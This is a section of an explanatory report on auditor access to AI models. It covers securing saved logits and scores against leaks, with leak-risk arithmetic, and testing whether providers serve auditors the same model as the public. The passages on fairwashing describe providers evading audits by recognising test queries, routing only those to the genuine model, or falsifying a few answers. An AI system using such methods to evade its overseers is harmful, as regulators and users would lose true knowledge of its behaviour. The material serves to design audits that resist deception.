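The thief would recover the weight of −0.30 almost exactly. Rounding protects less in a large saved file than in a comparison between two applications. The file would also expose the applicants' financial details, which could do more harm than the loss of the model. The auditor should therefore remove names, store the applications separately from the scores, and delete whichever file she no longer needs.

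For the language model, 10,000 full lists of 100,000 logits contain a billion numbers. At two bytes each, they take up 2 gigabytes and fit on a cheap memory stick.

METR's published security practice shows how an evaluator can protect such files. METR sorts information into six confidentiality levels, from public to restricted even within METR. Staff put the level in the names of documents and chat channels, and technical controls stop them from sharing a document outside METR unless someone has explicitly marked it for sharing. Each evaluation of an unreleased model has its own secret copy of the code, which only the people working on that evaluation can open. Staff can log in only with phishing-resistant credentials, and most services accept only approved devices.

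METR also trains new staff individually, with mock questioning about sensitive subjects. In its policy, it warns them about indirect leaks, such as a calendar entry on a meeting-room display or a bet on a public prediction market about something they know from work. Even confirming that METR has no access to a model can reveal information. Charnock and colleagues warn that organisations that evaluate several companies' models could unintentionally carry knowledge from one company to another.

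These measures limit how many files a thief can reach through one account, but they can't stop a researcher on the evaluation from misusing replies she needs to read. METR describes its own controls but publishes no figures on how often they fail, so it's unclear how much they reduce the risk.

### A provider's employee

An employee who can copy a model's weights does not need an auditor tier. But the tier creates new opportunities for other staff, such as those who manage auditors' accounts or maintain the query logs. They could give an accomplice access to full logits, reset a query budget or copy an auditor's saved replies.

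In May 2025, KrebsOnSecurity (2025) reported that a member of xAI's technical staff had exposed a key on GitHub that opened at least 60 private or specially trained models. GitGuardian, a company that searches public code for exposed keys, warned only the employee on 2 March, which left the key still active on 30 April, when GitGuardian contacted xAI's security team. At 500 queries a day, someone with the key could have used up a 10,000-query budget in 20 of those 59 days. KrebsOnSecurity's July article describes the same person as a government employee, so it's uncertain whether this was purely an insider's mistake.

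Charnock and colleagues recommend borrowing separation of duties from other industries, so that no one person controls every step of a sensitive task. One employee could approve an auditor's tier, another could activate it and a third could review the log. The system should block activation unless the first two have both signed off, since a written rule won't stop someone with the technical power to ignore it.

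The auditor's organisation can divide outputs in the same way. If three researchers each receive about 3,333 of the 10,000 lists of logits, none of them alone can work out a hidden dimension of 4,096, but any two can by pooling their lists. The division makes the audit harder because nobody can examine all the results. It therefore suits questions that the researchers can answer by combining averages.

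### How risk grows with the number of holders

Suppose each organisation has a 2% chance of a leak in a year, twice the figure assumed earlier, and that leaks are independent. The chance of at least one leak in a year is then 9.6% with five organisations and 64% with fifty. With 35, a leak is more likely than not. Nobody has measured the true rate for AI auditors, so these figures only illustrate how the risk grows with the number of organisations.

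Counting organisations can also understate how many people have access. *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes David Lindner, a corporate security officer, who thought that thousands of people probably had access across the roughly 40 companies Anthropic had admitted, and that a leak was almost inevitable. The number of people is his estimate. If, for example, 2,000 people each had a 0.1% chance of leaking in a year, the chance of at least one leak would be 86%.

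The assumption of independence is doubtful. Auditors may use the same cloud service, analysis software or contractor, so one attack could affect them all. One leak can also make another easier, as when the forum members used information from Mercor's breach to find Mythos.

If fifty organisations each have an independent 2% chance of a leak, the chance of at least one leak is 64%. Suppose instead that each has a 1% chance of a leak through its own mistake, and there is also a 1% chance that a shared tool exposes all fifty. Each organisation's total risk is still about 2%, and the chance of at least one leak falls to 40%, but the chance that all fifty leak together rises from practically zero to 1%. A joint leak matters most when each auditor holds only part of what an attacker needs. For example, if fifty auditors each have 100 full lists of logits from a model with a hidden dimension of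 4,096, no single auditor's leak reveals that dimension, but a breach of the shared tool supplies 5,000 lists, which is enough to reveal it.

### Preventing a copy and tracing it afterwards

Some remedies act before anyone has copied the model or taken the data. Others help only to find or punish the person responsible.

| Remedy | When it acts | Where it helps most | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
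| Confidentiality levels | Before | Stolen accounts and careless talk | Dishonest people on the evaluation |
| Separation of duties | Before | Provider's employees | People who work together |
| Query monitoring | Before, if it blocks queries automatically; otherwise after | Distillation and stolen credentials | Attacks that look like the audit, and sales of saved replies |
| Fast revocation | Before, if the attack takes longer than the response | Stolen credentials | Replies that someone has already saved |
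| Deletion duties | Before, if deletion comes before the theft | Stolen files | Secret copies |
| Per-auditor marks | After, though they may deter people | Leaked files | Models rebuilt from the files |
| Contractual penalties | After, though they may deter people | Dishonest auditors with money to lose | Thieves outside the contract |

Monitoring is good at finding distillation because the volume of requests is large and the prompts are repetitive. Anthropic says it traced some accounts to particular DeepSeek researchers through request metadata, and detected MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training. But by then the campaign had collected a great deal of text. MiniMax also redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of its release.

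The NSA, CISA and the FBI recommend that providers watch for new accounts that immediately reach their maximum usage, share warning signs with each other, and subtly alter the replies they send to suspected copiers. If a provider suspects an auditor, it should pause her access and tell her why rather than alter her replies, because a false alarm would then corrupt the audit without her knowledge.

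Marks in the outputs can show whose file leaked. Suppose the lender picks 20 of the 10,000 cases and, for each auditor, randomly rounds each of those scores up or down. One auditor might receive 0.7006 as 0.70 and another as 0.71. The chance that a particular innocent auditor has the same pattern as a leaked file is

$$\frac{1}{2^{20}} \approx \frac{1}{1{,}000{,}000}$$

The marks change the average of all the scores by at most 0.00002, so they hardly affect the audit. But two auditors who compare their files will find about half of the marks and can remove them. The marks also have almost no effect on weights fitted to all 10,000 scores, so they wouldn't identify the source of a copied model. A match shows whose file leaked, but not whether the auditor sold it or a thief stole it.

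Different scores for the same application could also make auditors suspect that the lender is giving them different models. The lender should deposit the list of marks with an independent party before the audit, so that someone can later explain the differences.

Deleting files early can reduce the risk considerably. If the whole 2% yearly risk comes from theft of saved files, keeping them for 30 days instead of a year lowers it to about 0.17% per auditor. For fifty independent auditors, the chance of at least one theft falls from 64% to 8%. This works only if auditors delete every copy, including backups, and a signed certificate can't prove that they have. Keeping sensitive outputs in a secure environment from the start avoids relying on a certificate.

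Penalties have to be large to deter copying that is hard to detect. If a copied model is worth $1 million and the provider has a 10% chance of catching the culprit, the penalty must exceed $10 million to make copying unprofitable. A university group couldn't pay that, and an honest one might refuse to sign the contract. A professional auditor may worry more about losing all future access. Neither threat deters someone using a stolen credential, because that person never signed the contract and has no access of their own to lose.

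## Checking that auditors and the public are served the same model

The access controls on the auditor tier also let the provider tell which queries come from auditors. A dishonest provider can therefore serve auditors a better-behaved model than the one it serves everyone else, in which case the audit would describe a model that no customer uses.

The lender wouldn't need a second model. Suppose it approves 55% of men and 45% of women, and the regulator tolerates a gap of 5 percentage points. The researcher submits 2,500 applications from each group. If the lender changes 125 of the women's refusals to approvals, their approval rate rises to 50% and the lender passes, having falsified only 2.5% of its 5,000 answers. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) shows that with 400 queries split evenly, a provider can hide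 one percentage point of the gap between groups by changing two answers.

They also cite a 2025 Reuters report that Meta monitored the keywords Japanese regulators were using to find scam ads in its public Ad Library, ran the same searches itself and deleted the ads.

### Asking as an ordinary user

One remedy is for the auditor to pose as an ordinary user. Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues (2023), in *On the relevance of APIs facing fairwashed audits*, studied a regulator that collects answers this way as well as through an official API. They assume the platform falsifies only what it sends through the API.

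The method works if the public answers let the regulator predict what the API should return. In one simulation, a video platform's API reported each creator's earnings, while its website showed the views and pay rate of each video, so the regulator could calculate those earnings independently. The platform paid a third of its creators ten times as much per view as the rest, and hid this by understating the earnings of 20% of the favoured group. With about 200 queries split between measuring the unfairness and checking the API, the regulator had a 96% chance of finding at least one contradiction.

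The method fails if the public answers give no information about what the API returns, because the platform can then lie through the API without contradicting them. It also fails if the platform falsifies the public answers that the regulator collects. Between these extremes, success depends on how accurately the regulator can predict one set of answers from the other.

Garcia Bourrée and colleagues also prove that if public answers are good enough to verify everything in the API, a regulator who can collect enough of them doesn't need the API. So if such a regulator still needs the API, public answers can't fully verify it. Output tiers have this problem because public labels can confirm the auditor's labels, but not the scores that are the reason for having an auditor tier. If the lender doubled every logit it sent to the researcher, all the approvals would still match, and she would need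 repayment records to notice that the scores were too extreme.

The auditor tier can still save a lot of work, because a few hundred public answers are enough to check thousands of labels.

### Counting disagreements

For a classifier such as the credit model, the check has four steps:

1. Pick applications at random from those in the audit.
2. Convert each auditor-tier score to a label with the lender's cut-off of 0.5, leaving out any score that rounds to exactly 0.50.
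3. Get the public tier's label for the same applications.
4. Count the disagreements.

If a share $d$ of all answers differ, the chance that $n$ random checks find at least one disagreement is

$$1-(1-d)^n$$

If a researcher finds no disagreement in 299 checks, she can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of the answers differ. To lower that limit to 0.1% with the same confidence, she needs 2,995 checks with no disagreement.

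The lender that falsified 125 of 5,000 answers would be easier to catch. The researcher needs 119 random checks, or 59 if she suspects the lender changed women's results and checks only those.

The credit model always gives the same answer to the same application, so a single disagreement between the tiers means that either the applications entered or the models answering them differed. Before accusing the lender, the researcher should repeat the query through both tiers to rule out a typing error or a model update between the two queries.

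### Keeping the checks anonymous

These calculations assume that the lender can't recognise the public queries as checks. If it can, it gives matching answers to those and falsifies the rest. Godinot and colleagues include this in their formula for the chance of detection:

$$1-(1-qd)^n$$

Here $q$ is the probability that the provider fails to recognise a check. If the lender recognises half of the checks, the researcher needs 598 instead of 299, and if it recognises all of them, no number is enough.

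A provider could recognise a check from its account, payment card, network address, timing or input. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes how a provider could compare incoming prompts with known test questions and send only the matches to the genuine model. An auditor should therefore use accounts with no link to her or her university, spread the queries over time and avoid published test questions. She can also change a harmless detail, such as raising an applicant's income by $1, to avoid an exact match, but the provider could still look for near matches.

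The order of the queries matters too. If the public query comes first, the provider can save its answer and repeat it to the auditor, while falsifying its answers in all the cases she doesn't check. If the auditor's query comes first, the provider has to give a member of the public the falsified answer to stay consistent.

The researcher may not need to submit any public applications, because her audit uses past applications and the people who made them already know whether they got a loan. After receiving all the scores, she can ask a few hundred randomly chosen applicants, through someone the lender doesn't control, to share their decision letters. The lender can't change those letters, though it may have updated its model since sending them.

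For other services, the access agreement should permit covert accounts, which the provider's terms might otherwise forbid. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues also warn that data an auditor collects from a public website may not count as legal evidence.

### When there are no trustworthy public answers

Several of the same researchers later studied what an auditor can do without any answers she knows to be genuine. In *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot et al., 2025), the auditor collects cases whose correct answers she knows, such as loan applicants who did or didn't repay. She suspects manipulation if the provider's answers are wrong more often than a good model's would be. She must keep the cases secret, because a provider that knows them can choose answers that look both fair and accurate.

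This check works poorly when even honest models make many mistakes, because falsified answers look like ordinary errors. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues tested it on census data and photographs of celebrities, with up to 5,000 queries. As the number of queries grew, the amount of unfairness a platform could hide fell to zero only for an easy task, recognising whether someone was smiling. The platform could still hide some when the task was predicting employment. Repayment is also hard to predict, so for the lender this check would probably be weaker than decision letters.

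Godinot and colleagues instead hide which cases the auditor will use. The provider labels a much larger set of cases and sends the auditor a digest that commits it to those labels. The auditor then retrieves the labels she wants through private information retrieval, a cryptographic method that hides which database entries someone reads. To be reasonably sure of passing, a dishonest provider has to falsify many more labels, and each false label is another chance to be caught. The auditor still needs some independently labelled cases, which she can get through the provider's public API.

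### Comparing sampled text with stated probabilities

A language model can give different answers to the same question, so one disagreement between the public and auditor tiers doesn't show that the tiers use different models. The auditor has to ask the public tier the same question many times and compare how often it gives a particular answer with the probability the auditor tier reports for that answer.

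In the Eiffel Tower example, the auditor tier gives "Yes" a probability of 0.756. If the public tier uses the same model at temperature 1, about 302 of 400 replies should begin with "Yes", with a standard deviation of 8.6. A count of 270 would be almost four standard deviations too low. But the language model's auditor tier rounds log-probabilities to one decimal to protect the model, which makes this check less sensitive. The auditor sees −0.3 and knows only that the true probability is between about 0.705 and 0.779. At 0.705, the expected count is 282, so a count of 270 would not be unusual.

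Sending one question 400 times would also look suspicious. The auditor can instead ask 400 different yes-or-no questions once each and compare the number of "Yes" answers with the sum of the stated probabilities of "Yes". Deviations in opposite directions can cancel out in the total, so she should also make the same comparison within groups of questions.

Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026) designed *Ventor-QTest*, a tool from Tencent's Zhuque Lab, to check companies that host open-weight models. It needs only text from the service under test, which it compares with probabilities from a trusted reference. An auditor could use the public tier as the service and the auditor tier as the reference.

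One part of the tool sends the same short prompts many times and counts the answers. If answer $i$ has a reference probability of $\pi_i$ and makes up a share $\theta_i$ of the replies, the difference is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

$$\sum_i \theta_i \log\frac{\theta_i}{\pi_i}$$

Suppose the reference probabilities are 0.8 for "Yes" and 0.2 for "No", but 50 replies contain 30 "Yes" and 20 "No". The divergence is $0.6\log(0.6/0.8)+0.4\log(0.4/0.2)$, or 0.105. Even a faithful service would show an average divergence of about 0.01 by chance, so the tool subtracts an estimate of this baseline. It also adjusts the shares for the small sample.

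The other part looks for occasional large deviations in long texts. For each token, the reference calculates the surprise, $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability it gave that token, and subtracts the average surprise under its own probabilities. If the text follows those probabilities, the differences average close to zero. Wu and colleagues collected 20 texts of 500 tokens from each of seven services offering a DeepSeek model, including DeepSeek's own. The table shows the average divergence over 12 short prompts and the size of the average surprise difference in the long texts.

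| Service | Divergence on short prompts | Median difference in long texts | Largest difference in long texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek (official) | −0.001 | 0.005 | 0.035 |
| Aliyun | 0.570 | 0.008 | 0.029 |
| Ark | 0.159 | 0.007 | 0.029 |
| Baidu Qianfan | 0.188 | 0.006 | 0.020 |
| StreamLake | 0.295 | 0.004 | 0.050 |
| DeepInfra | 0.119 | 0.005 | 0.035 |
| DigitalOcean | 0.125 | 0.009 | 0.060 |

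On the short prompts, all six outside services differed significantly from the reference, while DeepSeek's own service did not. On the long texts, StreamLake had the smallest median difference but the second-largest maximum, which suggests that a service can usually match the reference and occasionally depart from it. But DeepSeek's own maximum was at least as large as those of four outside services, so a large difference doesn't prove that a service is running a different model.

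The results don't show why the services differed. Wu and colleagues say a provider that recognises the test questions can defeat the test, and they assume the reference is authentic and independent of the service. In an output-tier scheme, one company runs both the reference and the service, so a match shows only that the two tiers agree on the questions asked.

The short-prompt test suits the language model's auditor tier because it can use log-probabilities for fixed tokens such as "Yes" and "No". The long-text test needs information about 10,000 positions per service, and returning the full list of probabilities at each one would reveal the model's hidden dimension. The provider could instead return only the probability of the token that appeared and the expected surprise at each position.

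### Comparing text with text

An auditor without log-probabilities can compare two collections of replies. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, count how many positions in two replies to the same prompt contain the same token. If replies from the auditor tier match each other at 20 of 50 positions on average, replies from the public tier match each other at 22, and a reply from each tier matches at only 15, the difference is

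$$20+22-2\times15=12$$

If the same model wrote all the replies, the difference should be close to zero. To find out whether a difference of 12 could be due to chance, the auditor pools the replies, splits them randomly into two groups and recalculates the difference, perhaps 1,000 times. She rejects the claim that the models are the same if fewer than 5% of the random splits give a difference of 12 or more.

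Gao and colleagues used 25 prompts with an average of 10 replies each. In simulations, their test had a median 77.4% chance of detecting changes such as watermarking or quantization, which stores a model's weights less precisely to save money. In summer 2024, they tested 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models and found that the outputs of 11 differed from those of the weights Meta had published. Each audit cost less than $1.

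Cai and colleagues had less success with the same kind of test on smaller models, where it usually detected 8-bit quantization little more than 5% of the time, about the rate of false alarms. A provider can make detection even harder by sending only some queries to the cheaper model. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), which applied the test to unofficial resellers, cautions that a pass covers only the sampled questions and doesn't certify that a service is faithful.

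### False alarms

The two tiers can give different answers even when the provider is honest. If the provider updates the public model on Tuesday and the auditor tier on Wednesday, answers to queries sent in between can differ. The auditor should alternate queries between the tiers and repeat a failed test a few days later.

Numerical precision can also change a model's probabilities slightly. Gao and colleagues therefore compared each service with Meta's weights at 32-bit and 16-bit precision, and flagged a service only if it differed from both. This prevents some false alarms but makes real changes harder to detect.

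Sampling settings can have a larger effect. At temperature 0.5, the probability of "Yes" in the Eiffel Tower example rises from 0.76 to about 0.95, although the weights are the same. If the public tier doesn't let users set the temperature, the auditor needs to know which temperature the provider uses.

A system prompt, the hidden instructions a provider puts before a user's question, can also change the answers. Cai and colleagues told models from Google, Mistral and Alibaba to say they were Meta's Llama, which made asking a model its name a much less reliable way to identify it. Even when system prompts explain why answers differ, the difference can matter. If the public chatbot has instructions that the auditor's version lacks, the audit may miss behaviour that users encounter.

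The access agreement should define "the same model" as a complete configuration: weights, precision, system prompt, sampling settings and safety filters. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) similarly counts an alarm as false only when the service runs the claimed model in the reference configuration.

An auditor who runs a weekly test with a 5% false-alarm rate can expect two or three false alarms a year even if the provider is honest. She should therefore confirm a failure with new questions before reporting it.

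### Signed identifiers and attestation

A provider can attach a signed fingerprint of the model's weights and configuration to every reply. If the fingerprints differ between the auditor and public tiers, the auditor immediately knows that one tier has been updated or has a different system prompt. The signature also stops the provider from later denying which model it claimed to use. But it doesn't prove that this model produced the reply, because a dishonest provider can sign a false fingerprint. A regulator that later obtains the weights can check whether they match the fingerprint, but not whether the provider used them for a particular reply.

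Hardware attestation offers stronger evidence. A secure enclave measures the program it loads, and the chip signs that measurement with a key the provider can't read. If the measurement covers the weights and settings, the auditor can check that both tiers run the same program. Cai and colleagues consider this promising, but it requires providers to adopt suitable hardware. Godinot and colleagues point out that everyone also has to trust the manufacturer.

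Even a genuine attestation leaves gaps. The approved program could contain two models and choose between them based on who is asking, so someone has to inspect its code. A filter outside the enclave could change replies before they reach the public. The provider could also run an enclave for auditors and send ordinary users elsewhere, unless users' own software checks the attestation and the enclave signs each reply.

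Cryptographic proofs can show that a particular model produced a reply without revealing its weights or requiring special hardware, but they are slow. Gao and colleagues cite a 2022 system that took 41 minutes to prove one prediction by a small image classifier. *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (2026) also points out that proving an audit's calculation correct doesn't show that the auditor used the model's real answers, so an auditor colluding with the provider could still certify a false result.
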